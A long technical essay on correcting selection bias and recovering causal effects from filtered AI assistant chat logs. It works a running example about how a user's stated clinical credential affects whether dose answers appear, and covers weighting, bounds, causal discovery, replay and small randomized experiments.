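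Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, separate three quantities that people tend to run together in this situation. They imagine a company whose new workplace programme reduces sick days but also persuades some employees with chronic illnesses to stay. Comparing sick days among current employees with and without the programme mixes its effect on each person with its effect on who works there. For the assistant's 1,800 dangerous questions, the three quantities are:

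- **All conversations:** the effect of a credential is 20 points.
- **Two hypothetical logs:** if every user stated a credential, 16.7% of logged answers would contain a dose, and if nobody did, 7.9% would. Mathur and Shpitser call this gap, here 8.8 points, the net treatment difference. It correctly predicts what a dashboard would show, but it isn't an effect on any fixed set of conversations.
- **The 1,208 conversations actually logged:** the rates alone don't determine this effect, because it depends on what would have happened in each conversation.

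We can calculate the last of these by assuming that stating a credential never stops a user from getting a dose. Then in 20% of dangerous conversations, the user gets a dose only if they state a credential. The 1,000 conversations with a credential include 200 of this kind. All 200 users got a dose, so the filter left 40 of these conversations. The 800 without a credential include 160 of this kind, and the filter left them all because none of those users got a dose. The remaining 200 conversations are 16.6% of the 1,208 in the log, so the effect is 16.6 points.

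Equal deletion in both groups left the odds ratio unchanged, but other kinds of selection can bias it. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) describes a common kind of study where this happens. Researchers estimate the effect of alcohol by comparing drivers who were at fault with drivers who weren't, using records of severe crashes. With confounders held fixed, the odds ratio is recoverable only if S is independent of the exposure given the outcome, or of the outcome given the exposure. Neither condition holds here, because alcohol makes people drive faster, and speed makes a crash severe enough to record, whoever is at fault. The resulting odds ratio isn't a causal effect even for the drivers in the records.

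### Weighting by the chance of being kept

The dose company's deletion filter fails the graphical test, but the company knows the deletion rate, which the graph leaves out. Inverse probability weighting uses that rate to count each logged conversation as 1 divided by its probability of being kept, so a dose answer with a 20% chance of being kept counts as five conversations.

```
credential:      100 / 0.2 = 500 doses      500 / 1 = 500 non-doses      rate 50%
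no credential:    48 / 0.2 = 240 doses      560 / 1 = 560 non-doses      rate 30%
```

The correction recovers the 20-point effect, along with the 3.6 points over both topics. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid relying on retention probabilities because analysts often can't get them, but a company that wrote the filter may well have them.

Weighting magnifies random variation in how many doses survive. If each of the 500 doses has a 20% chance of survival, the number kept will typically differ from the expected 100 by about 9, and weighting each by 5 makes the restored count off by about 45. The effect on the estimated percentage depends on the denominator. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the known number of conversations, and the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights. If 109 doses survive, Horvitz–Thompson gives 545/1,000 = 54.5% and Hájek gives 545/1,045 = 52.2%. The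 Hájek estimator is slightly biased but usually varies less.

Every kind of conversation must also have some chance of being kept. Suppose that 100 of the 500 doses exceed a daily maximum and the filter always deletes those. Of the other 400, 80 survive, and weighting restores the total to 400. Weighting cannot recover the first 100, because none of them are in the log. However, comparing the sum of the weights, 900, with the tally of 1,000 requests shows that some are missing. Very small probabilities also cause problems, because one conversation kept with probability 0.001 counts as a thousand.

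Using the wrong weights can produce a larger error than using none. In the earlier example, the filter deleted 95% of doses for users with a credential and 80% for everyone else, leaving 25 and 48. The unweighted difference was about −3 points. An analyst who assumes that the filter kept 20% in both groups restores 125 doses among 625 conversations with a credential, a rate of 20% against 30%, and reports an effect of −10 points. The true effect is +20. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018), a simulation study of research that uses genetic variants to estimate causal effects, found that when the bias was moderate and the selection model was wrong, the "cure could be worse than the disease". In the example, the total again reveals the mistake, because the weights sum to 625 when 1,000 requests arrived from users with a credential.

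A company that doesn't know the retention rates can sometimes estimate them. Suppose the filter gives each answer a danger score, deletes conversations based only on that score and chance, and keeps the score after deleting the text. The share of conversations kept at each score then estimates the retention rate, which the company can use to calculate the weights.

Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias*, prove that this works even when the recorded variable is a consequence of both the treatment and the outcome, a case the selection-backdoor criterion doesn't allow. They simulate a trial of a malaria drug that has no effect on malaria. Both the drug and malaria can cause fever, and people with a fever are much more likely to take the blood test that detects malaria. With their settings, 57% of tested people on the drug would have malaria,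 compared with 68% of tested people not on it, so the drug looks protective. With 10,000 people, the 95% confidence interval from the tested group almost never contained zero, the true effect. Weighting each tested person by the chance of a test, given whether they had a fever, brought the estimates to zero.

Zhang and Lu also give a version without weights. The analyst estimates the malaria rate at each level of fever from the tested people, then averages those rates over everybody in the same arm of the trial. The dose company would average over all scores in the credential group, and separately over all scores in the other group. Pooling the two groups' scores would be wrong, since the credential can change the score.

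### When only the number of deletions is known

Now suppose nobody wrote the rule down. The arrival tally shows that the log is missing 400 of the 1,000 dangerous questions with a credential and 192 of the 800 without, but nobody knows what the missing answers contained. The analyst can still work out the two extreme cases, in which either none or all of the missing answers contained a dose.

```
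credential:       from  100/1,000 = 10%    to  (100 + 400)/1,000 = 50%
no credential:    from   48/800   =  6%    to   (48 + 192)/800   = 30%

lowest effect:    10 − 30 = −20 points
highest effect:   50 −  6 = +44 points
```

No ordinary questions are missing, so over both topics the effect is between −3.6 and +7.9 points. More traffic wouldn't narrow these bounds, because the range for each group is exactly as wide as its missing share, 40 points for one and 24 for the other. Bounds are therefore informative mainly when the filter is light. If only 2% of each group were missing, the range for the effect would be 4 points wide.

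Bounds that include zero can still help with a decision. In *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, Huang and Wu (2024) derive bounds for cases where an analyst can't fully remove either confounding or selection bias. They give these bounds to a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and observing the results. If one option's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the algorithm doesn't need to try the first option. When the bounds are too loose to rule out any option, the algorithm does no worse than one that starts without past data.

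The analyst can narrow the range by adding knowledge. Let q1 be the share of missing answers that contained a dose in the credential group, and q0 the share in the other group. Then:

```
effect in points  =  4  +  40 × q1  −  24 × q0
```

If the company's engineers confirm that the filter removes only dose answers, both shares are 1 and the effect is 20 points. The analyst can calculate this from the counts without the 80% figure. This works even if the filter deletes every dose answer, which would make weighting impossible.

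A weaker assumption is that the two shares are equal, without specifying their value. The effect is then between 4 and 20 points, so at least its sign is known. But the shares may differ. A filter that reacts to clinical abbreviations might delete many harmless answers to clinicians, which would make q1 smaller than q0.

This is a simple sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the unknown and reports how far it must move to change the conclusion. The effect here is zero when q1 = 0.6 × q0 − 0.1. So even if every missing answer in the group without a credential was a dose, the effect is negative only if fewer than half of the missing answers in the credential group were doses. A reader who knows the filter can judge whether that is believable. The method's weakness is that the analyst chooses the range of values to try, and a narrow range can make a fragile result look solid.

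### Reviewing a random sample of the deleted records

It's usually better to check a sample of the deleted conversations. Suppose the filter moves them to a restricted store for a month, and reviewers open 50 at random from each group, with and without a credential. If all 50 in each group contain a dose, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 94% of the missing answers in that group did. That puts the dose rate between about 48% and 50% with a credential, and between about 29% and 30% without. The effect is then between about 18 and 21 points, compared with the earlier bounds of −20 to +44.

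A mixed result would be less precise but still useful. In the worst case, where half of the reviewed answers contain a dose, the standard error of the effect is about 3.3 points. A hundred reviewed records are enough for this precision because the analyst already knows what the logged conversations contain, so the review only has to cover the rest.

The sample has to be random. Conversations that users complained about or appealed are not a random sample, because they went through a second filter. If reviewers can't open some of the sampled records, the analyst should apply the bounds to those records rather than quietly replace them with others.

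Some conversations are deleted so that nobody can read them, for example when a user asks for erasure. If its privacy rules allow it, the company may still be able to label each answer automatically as "dose" or "no dose" before deletion and add the label to a tally. The tally contains no text, but it determines q1 and q0 up to labelling errors.

### Modelling the missing answers

If the text is gone and nobody labelled it, the analyst has to rely on a model of what it contained, or on a range of guesses.

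| Method | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Retention probabilities are correct and above zero | Wrong or tiny probabilities |
| Outcome model | Given the recorded inputs, missing answers resemble logged ones | The filter reacts to the answer itself |
| Doubly robust estimation | Either the outcome model or the retention model is correct | Both models leave out the same thing |
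| Heckman correction | Linear equations with normally distributed errors | The errors have another shape |
| Sensitivity analysis | The truth is within the range tried | The range is too narrow |

An outcome model learns from the logged rows how the answer depends on the inputs, then predicts the answers for everyone. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) develops a version for continuous outcomes and uses bank loans as its example. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lent them money, but it knows the income, job and spending of a wider group. The method fits a regression to the loans the bank made and applies it to the wider group. It uses job type to correct for financial literacy, a confounder the bank can't observe. Without confounding, its estimates vary less than those of an earlier regression method, which had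 clearly outperformed weighting and doubly robust estimators in its developers' tests.

This approach would work well for the dose log that keeps a tenth of ordinary questions, because whether a question is logged depends only on its topic. It fails for the filter that deletes doses. Among logged dangerous questions with a credential, 16.7% of answers contain a dose, so the model predicts the same rate for the missing 400 and the estimate doesn't change.

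Doubly robust estimation combines an outcome model with a retention model. If m is the predicted chance of a dose and r the predicted chance of being kept, the estimate for each group is:

```
average over all conversations of   m  +  (S / r) × (dose − m)
```

Conversations with S = 0 contribute only m. If m is right, the second term averages to zero. If r is right, the second term corrects the errors in m. This protects against misjudging how the inputs matter, but it doesn't help when both models use only the inputs and the filter depends on the output. For dangerous questions with a credential, m is 16.7% and r is 60%, and the estimate is again 16.7%.

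The Heckman correction was designed for selection that depends on something unobserved. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes the original application, in which the economist James Heckman studied 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. Wages are observed only for women who work, and a woman works only if she can earn more than the lowest wage she would accept. Unobserved traits may affect both her wage and her decision to work.

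To make the correction, the analyst first estimates each woman's probability of working from facts available for everyone, such as education and number of children. The analyst then uses that probability to calculate how far, among similar women who work, the unobserved part of wages should be on average from its overall average, and adds the result as a term in the wage equation. This calculation assumes that the errors in both equations follow a joint normal distribution. Without assumptions of this kind, the effect can't be recovered, as Hünermund and Bareinboim point out, because a hidden common cause connects wages to S. The method is much more reliable if some variable affects whether a woman works but not what she earns. Otherwise the correction relies heavily on the exact shape of the normal curve.

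Qiu and colleagues extend this idea to more distribution shapes. If one end of a bell curve is cut off, the rest still shows where the middle was. They prove that, for filters that only thin out the data, the effect in the whole population is identifiable when outcomes follow a normal, Laplace, Pareto or log-normal distribution, even if selection depends on the outcome.

Their tests are encouraging but fairly undemanding. In simulations that kept about 3,000 of 5,000 rows, the new estimators had much less bias than weighting that ignored the selection. The researchers then took body mass index and diabetes diagnoses for 10,000 people from All of Us, a large American health database, generated an artificial outcome that satisfied their own assumptions, and kept about 2,500 rows. Even then, the estimators greatly reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The researchers suspect the remaining bias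 came from weak overlap between people with and without diabetes.

The dose company could try these estimators on a continuous outcome, such as answer length. They can't estimate how often answers contain a dose, because a yes-or-no outcome has no distribution curve to complete. Without counts or a known rule, a logged rate of 16.7% is consistent with any true rate above 0% and below 100%.

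## Working when the filter or the causal graph is unknown

The corrections so far all needed some outside information, such as a retention rate, a tally of arrivals or a causal graph that includes S. An analyst who inherits an old log may have none of these. The analyst can still build a causal model of the logged conversations alone, and sometimes the log contains evidence of its own causal structure, including the filter.

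### A causal model of the selected cases

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a conditioning operation that turns a causal model with a hidden filter into an ordinary causal model of the cases that pass the filter. In the paper's example, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and the two fail independently. A mechanic sees only cars that have failed to start.

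Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cars have a flat battery, 200 have a broken starter, and these figures include 20 cars with both faults. Then 280 cars fail to start and reach the mechanic:

| | Starter works | Starter broken |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charged | 0 | 180 |
| Battery flat | 80 | 20 |

The operation has three steps:

1. Merge the noise terms that the filter makes dependent. Among all 1,000 cars, the battery's condition carries no information about the starter. Among the 280, a car with a charged battery must have a broken starter, so the two noise terms become one joint term.
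2. Give the joint term the distribution it has among the selected cases, which here is the table divided by 280.
3. Remove the selection variable, putting its equation in place of it wherever another variable depends on it.

The rule for how a car starts stays the same. If the mechanic charges every battery, the new model predicts that 80 of the 280 cars, or 29%, will start. A model of all 1,000 cars would predict that 80% will start. The mechanic can get the right answer without considering the filter, provided the model describes the cars in the workshop.

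In the graph, a double-headed arrow now joins battery and starter. Such arrows usually stand for a hidden common cause, but Chen and colleagues also let them stand for hidden selection or a mixture of the two. This is useful because analysts often know that an association isn't causal without knowing where it came from. For example, age and country were associated among recorded COVID-19 cases from China and Italy in early 2020. Moving to Italy doesn't change a person's age, but the two populations already differed in age and the data included only infected people, so a double-headed arrow describes the association fairly.

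### Which interventions keep their meaning

The mechanic charges the batteries after the breakdown, so the repair can't change which cars broke down. The conditioned model gives correct results for any intervention like this, on a variable that has no direct or indirect effect on selection. For these interventions, selecting and then intervening gives the same result as intervening and then selecting.

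For causes of selection, the order of intervention and selection matters. Suppose someone had charged every battery before the breakdown. Only the 200 cars with broken starters would have failed, and none of those would start later. But among the original 280 cars, 29% would still have started later if their batteries had been charged before the breakdown. The conditioned model gives this second answer, which is a counterfactual about a fixed set of cars. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary structural causal model can give the first answer for every cause of selection. They therefore mark these variables as ones the analyst shouldn't intervene on.

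The dose company has this problem when its filter deletes dose answers, because a credential affects the answer and the answer affects deletion. A conditioned model would give the 16.6-point effect for the 1,208 conversations already in the log, but not the 8.8-point gap between the two hypothetical logs.

If stating a credential doesn't affect entry, the usual adjustment works with every term taken from the log:

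```
P(M | do(T = t), S = 1)  =  sum over w of  P(M | T = t, W = w, S = 1) × P(W = w | S = 1)
```

This calculation gave 13.7 points for the log with every dangerous question and a tenth of the ordinary ones. The analyst can do it without knowing the filter's rule, but needs to know that the credential has no influence on entry into the log and that adjusting for topic is enough. If nobody can confirm the first point, the log may provide some evidence.

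### Finding a graph with independence tests

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013; first presented in 1995) showed that this can work even when hidden causes and selection may both be present. The paper's results support the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm. FCI relies on faithfulness, so it will draw the wrong conclusion if two effects cancel exactly.

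The dose company has 1,800 dangerous questions, 1,000 with a credential and 800 without. Suppose it sends a random half of each group to a new model version that gives more weight to clinicians' credentials. The old version gives a dose for 50% of questions with a credential and the new one for 90%, while both give a dose for 30% of questions without one. The app then attaches a safety leaflet to 80% of answers with a dose and 20% of those without, based only on the answer. The log has four columns: credential (T), version (A), dose (M) and leaflet (L).

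With a complete log, FCI proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
2. Delete an edge if its two variables are independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. T and A are independent because a coin decided A. T and L are independent once M is fixed, and so are A and L. The edges T–M, A–M and M–L remain.
3. Look for colliders. T and A both have an edge to M but none to each other, and they were independent without holding M fixed. M must be a collider, so both edges get an arrowhead at M.
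4. Apply further rules. T and L became independent only with M fixed, so M isn't a collider between them. The edge from M to L therefore gets a tail at M and an arrowhead at L.

```
T o--> M <--o A
       M ---> L
```

The full algorithm includes extra tests, which don't change the result here. According to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023), the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, which can reduce accuracy in small samples. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) introduced a faster variant, Really Fast Causal Inference.

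### What the marks mean

The output is a partial ancestral graph, which represents every causal graph that would give the same test results. The marks at the ends of its edges have precise meanings, which Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, set out:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Arrowhead at M | M is not a cause of the variable at the other end, or of entry into the data |
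| Tail at M | M is a cause of the variable at the other end, or of entry, or of both |
| Circle at M | The tests don't settle which of these is true |
| Arrowheads at both ends | Neither variable causes the other, so a hidden common cause links them |
| Tails at both ends (an undirected edge) | Both variables are causes of entry |

"Cause" here includes indirect causes. In the example, the arrowheads at M mean that the answer doesn't affect whether a conversation enters the log, which is what the analyst wanted to know. The tail at M means that the answer affects either the leaflet or entry, so it must affect the leaflet.

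Under selection, a directed edge without that extra arrowhead doesn't always mean causation, although *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a directed edge as a causal relationship. Suppose a log keeps every conversation in which the user states a credential and a tenth of the others, and the user's job affects both the topic and whether they state a credential. The ancestral graph for this log has an arrow from credential to topic, even though stating a credential doesn't change the topic. The edge has a tail at credential only because stating one affects whether the conversation enters the log.

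Now return to the 1,800 questions and let the filter delete 80% of dose answers. The counts by model version become:

| | Old version | New version | Share on new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, before filtering | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| No credential, before filtering | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Credential, after filtering | 300 | 140 | 32% |
| No credential, after filtering | 304 | 304 | 50% |

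Credential and version are now associated, although the version was assigned at random. FCI keeps the edge between them, finds no collider, and leaves circles at the ends of every edge, so the log no longer determines the direction of any edge.

That failure is still informative, because a coin flip can't depend on what the user typed. The 18-point gap therefore means that either the randomisation broke or the filter responds to something that the credential and the version both affect. Any company that randomises a feature of its service can run this check with little effort, but it can miss selection effects. If the new version had given doses 70% of the time with a credential and 50% without, the same filter would have left a gap of under two points, too small to detect in about a thousand rows.

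Undirected edges would be more direct evidence of selection, but FCI can establish them only from special patterns. One is a ring of four variables with no colliders, in which opposite corners are independent conditional on the other two. Without selection, every edge has at least one arrowhead, so the ring has at least four. No corner can have two, because that would make it a collider, so each has exactly one and the arrows form a cycle. Each variable would then cause itself, which is impossible, so some edges must have no arrowheads, which requires selection.

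It's worth checking whether the software looks for such patterns. *Coordinated Multi-Neighborhood Learning on a Directed Acyclic Graph* (2024), for example, omits three of FCI's orientation rules because they matter only under selection, which it assumes is absent.

More often, the result is a circle. A single observational study generally can't distinguish confounding from selection, as *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) explains, so its method compares several environments. The dose company could try something similar by comparing the weeks before and after a filter change. If the company only needs the direct causes and effects of one variable, such as the dose, *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) offers an algorithm that looks for them without mapping everything else.

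### What newer methods add

FCI already extracts everything that independence tests can provide without further assumptions, according to *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025). To learn more, an analyst has to add something, such as the order of events, an experiment or an assumption about the shape of the data. The four recent papers below do this, but none includes a test on deployment logs from an AI system.

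The order of events can help distinguish selection from direct effects. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, assume that later items never affect earlier ones. Suppose turns 1 and 4 of the logged conversations are associated, and turn 3 affects turn 4. The analyst holds turns 2 and 4 fixed and tests whether turns 1 and 3 are associated. They will be associated if turn 1 affects turn 4 directly, because turn 4 is then a collider between them, and independent if the link between turns 1 and 4 comes only from a filter that depends on both.

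In simulations with 8 to 20 variables and 10,000 selected rows, the algorithm identified selection when the data met its conditions. When the data violated them, it misclassified some hidden common causes as direct effects. Zheng and colleagues also analysed two guitar parts from "Hotel California" and found that selection linked the first and fifth bars, which fits the song's chord progression. This result is only suggestive because the true causal graph of the music is unknown.

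The conditions are hard to meet in chat logs. If a filter links turns 1 and 4, for instance, turn 1 must have no link of any kind with turn 5. But a language model reads the whole conversation before each answer, so turn 1 can affect every later answer directly.

Experiments bring a different complication because researchers usually select their subjects before intervening. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) shows how this misleads standard methods. In its example, blood glucose and a measure of hearing are independent, and each is spread evenly between 1 and 2. A trial enrols only people with Alzheimer's disease, whose two values add up to at least 3. The treatment then lowers glucose by 0.5. An untreated patient with a glucose value of 1.25 must have a hearing value of at least 1.75. A treated patient with the same glucose value started at 1.75, so their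 hearing value could be as low as 1.25.

The treatment leaves the overall distribution of hearing unchanged but changes it at each glucose level, so a standard algorithm would conclude that hearing affects glucose. In another example, fields are chosen for their pest problems, and shrubs attract birds that eat the pests. After an ecologist plants more shrubs, shrubs and pests are associated even among fields with equal numbers of birds, as if shrubs now also reduced pests directly.

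The remedy is a graph with two copies of each variable that the intervention affects, one for its value when the filter was applied and one for its value after the intervention. The CDIS algorithm uses this graph to combine FCI results from data with and without interventions, assuming there are no hidden common causes. Even under that assumption, intervening on glucose alone can't distinguish selection from an effect of hearing on glucose, but also intervening on hearing can.

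In simulations with 5,000 selected rows, CDIS had an average precision above 0.7 in most settings, while other methods were generally below 0.65. At a precision of 0.7, three in ten of the reported arrows are wrong, so CDIS is an improvement but its graphs are still not reliable. Dai, Ng and colleagues also applied CDIS to data on 24 genes, where it found some known regulatory links, and to a trial of support for college students. The dose company would also be intervening after selection if it edited conversations taken from a filtered log.

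If the analyst already has a partial ancestral graph and wants the size of an effect, Chen and Mooij give an algorithm that returns either a formula valid for every causal graph the partial one represents, or FAIL if the effect is unidentified in at least one of those graphs. The effect is for the cases that would pass the filter after the intervention. In the complete dose log, the effect of the answer (M) on the leaflet (L) is identified as P(L | do(M)) = P(L | M), because the edge from T into M and the missing edge between T and L rule out a hidden common cause of M and L.

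The algorithm would return FAIL for the effect of the credential on the dose, because the circle at T does not rule out a hidden common cause. An analyst who knows how the system works may be able to rule one out, and the theory can incorporate some background knowledge and experimental data. But the result is theoretical, and its formulas are reliable only if the input graph is correct.

The most recent approach uses the shape of the data. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, study hard selection, where a filter keeps every case inside some region and deletes every case outside it. They use the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. Inside the region, the filter only divides the density by a constant:

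```
log p(x | S = 1)  =  log p(x) − log P(S = 1)
```

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it disappears from the slope. For a standard normal curve, the score at x is −x. Deleting everything above 1 moves the average from 0 to about −0.29, but the score at every remaining point is still −x.

The method, CHess, assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. It first finds which variables are joined by an edge. It then looks for a variable that affects none of the others, which it can identify because fewer independent noise terms contribute to such a variable's score. It removes that variable and repeats. This works in principle unless all effects are linear and all noise is Gaussian.

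CHess had mixed results against an older method, DirectLiNGAM, on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With five variables and skewed noise, the better version of CHess scored 0.76 when the filter kept a tenth of the data, against 0.64 for DirectLiNGAM. With ten variables, two versions of CHess scored 0.59 and 0.49, against 0.56. When the filter kept only a twentieth, they scored 0.51 and 0.64, against 0.54. On filtered measurements of 11 proteins, they scored 0.32 and 0.38, against 0.33. So the advantage of CHess depends on picking the right version, and the score is hard to estimate when the filter removes most of the data.

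CHess also wouldn't suit the dose filter, because a yes-or-no variable has no slope and deleting 80% of dose answers at random isn't hard selection. Answer length and numerical danger scores would be better candidates if the filter applied a fixed cutoff.

### Turning conversations into variables

All these methods need columns of values, but a conversation is text, so somebody has to decide what counts as a credential, a dangerous question or a dose. Zheng and colleagues faced a similar choice with music, and used one bar per variable for one piece and two bars for another. With text, it's easy to define two variables in a way that creates an association between them. If "ICU RN here" counts as both a credential and clinical vocabulary, the two columns will be correlated regardless of how users behave.

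To check for this, the analyst can remove the shared phrases from one of the definitions and rerun the tests. Having a second person write the coding rules independently also helps. If the graph changes a lot between the two sets of rules, it probably reflects the coding more than the assistant. Even a stable column can be too vague to intervene on because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an intervention on a summary variable may not correspond to any well-defined change in the detailed system.

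Deterministic filters cause a different problem because they can break faithfulness. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, one variable affects another only while a switch is off, but the data include only cases where the switch is on, so the effect leaves no association. Similarly, if the dose company's filter deleted every dose answer, the dose column would be constant. FCI would find it independent of everything and delete all its edges, as if nothing affected the dose. Signs of this problem are a column that never varies, a combination of values that never occurs, or a column that other columns predict perfectly.

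Turns within a conversation also depend on each other, but standard independence tests treat every row as separate evidence. Suppose the 10,000 conversations have five turns each, and turns from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The 50,000 rows then contain about as much information as 50,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or roughly 16,700, independent rows. Treating all 50,000 as independent will produce too many associations, so FCI will keep too many edges. The analyst can check for this by shuffling the credential labels between whole conversations, keeping each conversation's turns together. This removes any real association with the credential, so across many shuffles a test at the 5% level should find one about 5% of the time. If it finds one much more often, its p-values are too small. Several conversations from one user create the same problem, and the analyst can shuffle by user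 instead.

Finally, the labels usually come from a classifier that makes mistakes, and holding a badly measured variable fixed doesn't hold the real one fixed. In the complete log of 1,800 questions, the credential and the leaflet are independent once the dose is fixed. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of answers in each direction. Among answers it labels as doses, 77% of those with a credential have a leaflet, compared with 68% of the others. The true difference is zero, but the measured difference is about three standard errors, so FCI would probably keep a false edge between credential and leaflet.

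To find out whether classifier errors produced the edge, the analyst can check a random sample of labels by hand, separately for users with and without a credential, and repeat the test on the corrected sample with a confidence interval. If correcting the labels shrinks the gap between the two groups towards zero, the edge probably came from the classifier.

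## Replaying logged inputs and running small experiments

So far the analyst has used only answers that the assistant already gave, but a company that still has the network can also generate new ones. If a log holds everything the network received, an engineer can send the same context again as often as necessary. A doctor can't do the equivalent, because a patient who has taken one drug can't be returned to their earlier state of health to try another.

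A replay runs a chosen model again on a logged context, which may be edited first. An engineer might change the model version, A, and keep the context, or keep the version and delete "I'm a nurse" from the message. Both changes are interventions, so it no longer matters why users chose that version or mentioned their jobs. Replay can also show what a version would write before anyone has used it.

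### What replay supplies and what it leaves out

To measure how a credential affects the answers, the dose company could take 400 dangerous questions that state a credential and send each to the same model version twice, once as written and once with the credential removed. If the dose rates are near 50% with the credential and 30% without it, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points. For each form, running 400 questions once is better than running 40 questions ten times, because repeated runs average out the sampler's noise but not the differences between questions.

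Longer conversations are harder to edit. Suppose a nurse stated her job in her first message and the assistant's reply began "As a nurse, you'll know that". If the engineer deletes only her job from the first message, the reply refers to something she never said. The engineer could regenerate the reply, but the nurse's second message responded to the original, and nobody knows what she would have written after reading a different reply. Replay is therefore most reliable for a single answer. Even then, it can't show whether she would have been satisfied, because no user sees the replayed answer.

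Nor can replay restore contexts that are missing from the log, though it can undo part of the damage from a filter. Take the filter that deletes 80% of dose answers to dangerous questions, which left 600 conversations with a credential and a logged dose rate of 16.7%. Suppose, as before, that the true dose rate is 60% for questions with clinical details and 20% for those without, and that three quarters of the questions with a credential include details. The filter then leaves 390 questions with details and 210 without. Replaying them gives:

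```
(390 × 60%  +  210 × 20%) / 600  =  46%
```

The replay estimate is much closer to the true 50% because replay draws new, unfiltered answers. It's still 4 points low because the filter removed more of the questions that tend to get doses. Weighting the two kinds of question by their shares before filtering, 75% and 25%, removes the remaining error. But if the sampler always gave the same answer to the same context, replay would return 16.7% again, and correcting that would require the missing questions.

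This suggests that a company can test any log inexpensively by replaying the current version on the logged contexts and comparing the new answers with the logged ones. A gap like 46% against 16.7% means either that a filter is selecting on the output or that the replay differs from the live service.

### Adding user reactions with a small experiment

A company choosing between model versions usually cares about the user's reaction, Y, as well as the text. Logged ratings are confounded, because the user's state, U, affects both the choice of model and the reaction. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore get the outputs from replay and the ratings from a small experiment that assigns models at random. Their method rests on five assumptions:

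- A1: In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets.
- A2: Replay produces each output as often as the model would in live use. It also doesn't produce outputs that the experiment could never have shown for that context, since nobody would have rated them.
- A3: The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given user reacts to a given answer in the same way however the model was chosen. This fails if people are kinder to a model they picked themselves.
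- A4: Once the context and model are fixed, the user's state has no bearing on the output. This is the assumption that generally fails over many turns.
- A5: The experiment's contexts come from the population that the company wants an average for.

Let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the output is m. The value of model a in context x is then:

```
q(x, a)  =  E[ r*(x, M) ],   with M drawn by replaying model a on x
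```

Averaging q(x, a) over contexts gives the model's overall value, μ(a). The proof takes four steps.

1. By A1, the model is independent of U among users with the same context. By A4, the output carries no further information about U once the context and model are fixed. Together these make U independent of the model and output jointly, given X. The experimental users who saw a particular answer to a question are therefore a fair sample of everyone who asks it, and self-selection doesn't bias r*.
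2. By A3, users would react to that answer in the same way if the company gave everyone model a, so r* also holds under do(A = a).
3. By A2, replay produces answers with the frequencies they would have under do(A = a), so averaging r* over replayed answers gives q(x, a).
4. By A5, averaging q(x, a) over the experiment's contexts gives μ(a).

Suppose the dose company wants to compare its old and new versions on dangerous questions that include a credential. The old version gives a dose 50% of the time and the new one 90%. Otherwise, both refer the user to a doctor. Half the users are relaxed and half are hurried.

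| User | Satisfied by a dose | Satisfied by a referral | Chooses the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Hurried | 70% | 10% | 90% |

In the log, 67.0% of people who chose the old version are satisfied, compared with 66.2% of those who chose the new one, so the new version looks slightly worse. An experiment that assigns versions at random would find that doses satisfy 80% of users and referrals 30%. Combining these scores with the replayed dose rates gives the right answer:

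```
old version:   0.5 × 80%  +  0.5 × 30%  =  55%
new version:   0.9 × 80%  +  0.1 × 30%  =  75%
```

Replay can't correct the comparison if the scores come from the log. In the log, doses satisfy 77.7% of users and referrals satisfy 40.7%, because relaxed users mostly choose the old version and so receive most of the referrals. Using those scores gives 59.2% for the old version and 74.0% for the new one, a gain of 14.8 points when the true gain is 20. More logged ratings would make the 14.8 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 20. This is why Jin and Syrgkanis leave the log out of the proof.

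The company could also find the 20-point difference from the experiment alone, by comparing satisfaction in the two randomised groups, but replay makes the estimate more precise. With 100 users in each group, the direct comparison has a standard error of about 6.6 points. If replay has already determined how often each version gives a dose, the company only needs the experiment to estimate how much more a dose satisfies users than a referral. It can use every rating for that, whichever version wrote the answer, which reduces the standard error to about 2.7 points.

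### When the log helps

Real answers don't fall into two types, so an analyst has to train a statistical model to predict the rating from the text. Twenty or even two hundred experimental ratings may be too few for that. Adding a large log can then reduce the error if the bias it adds is smaller than the noise it removes.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using logs and experiments. For the summarisation test, they took 48 difficult news articles, saved one summary of each article from each of 20 systems, and had a language model score the summaries for qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness. They then drew simulated logs and experiments from this collection, with four types of user who valued different qualities. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended system was than the best one for each article, on a scale from 0 to 1.

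| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
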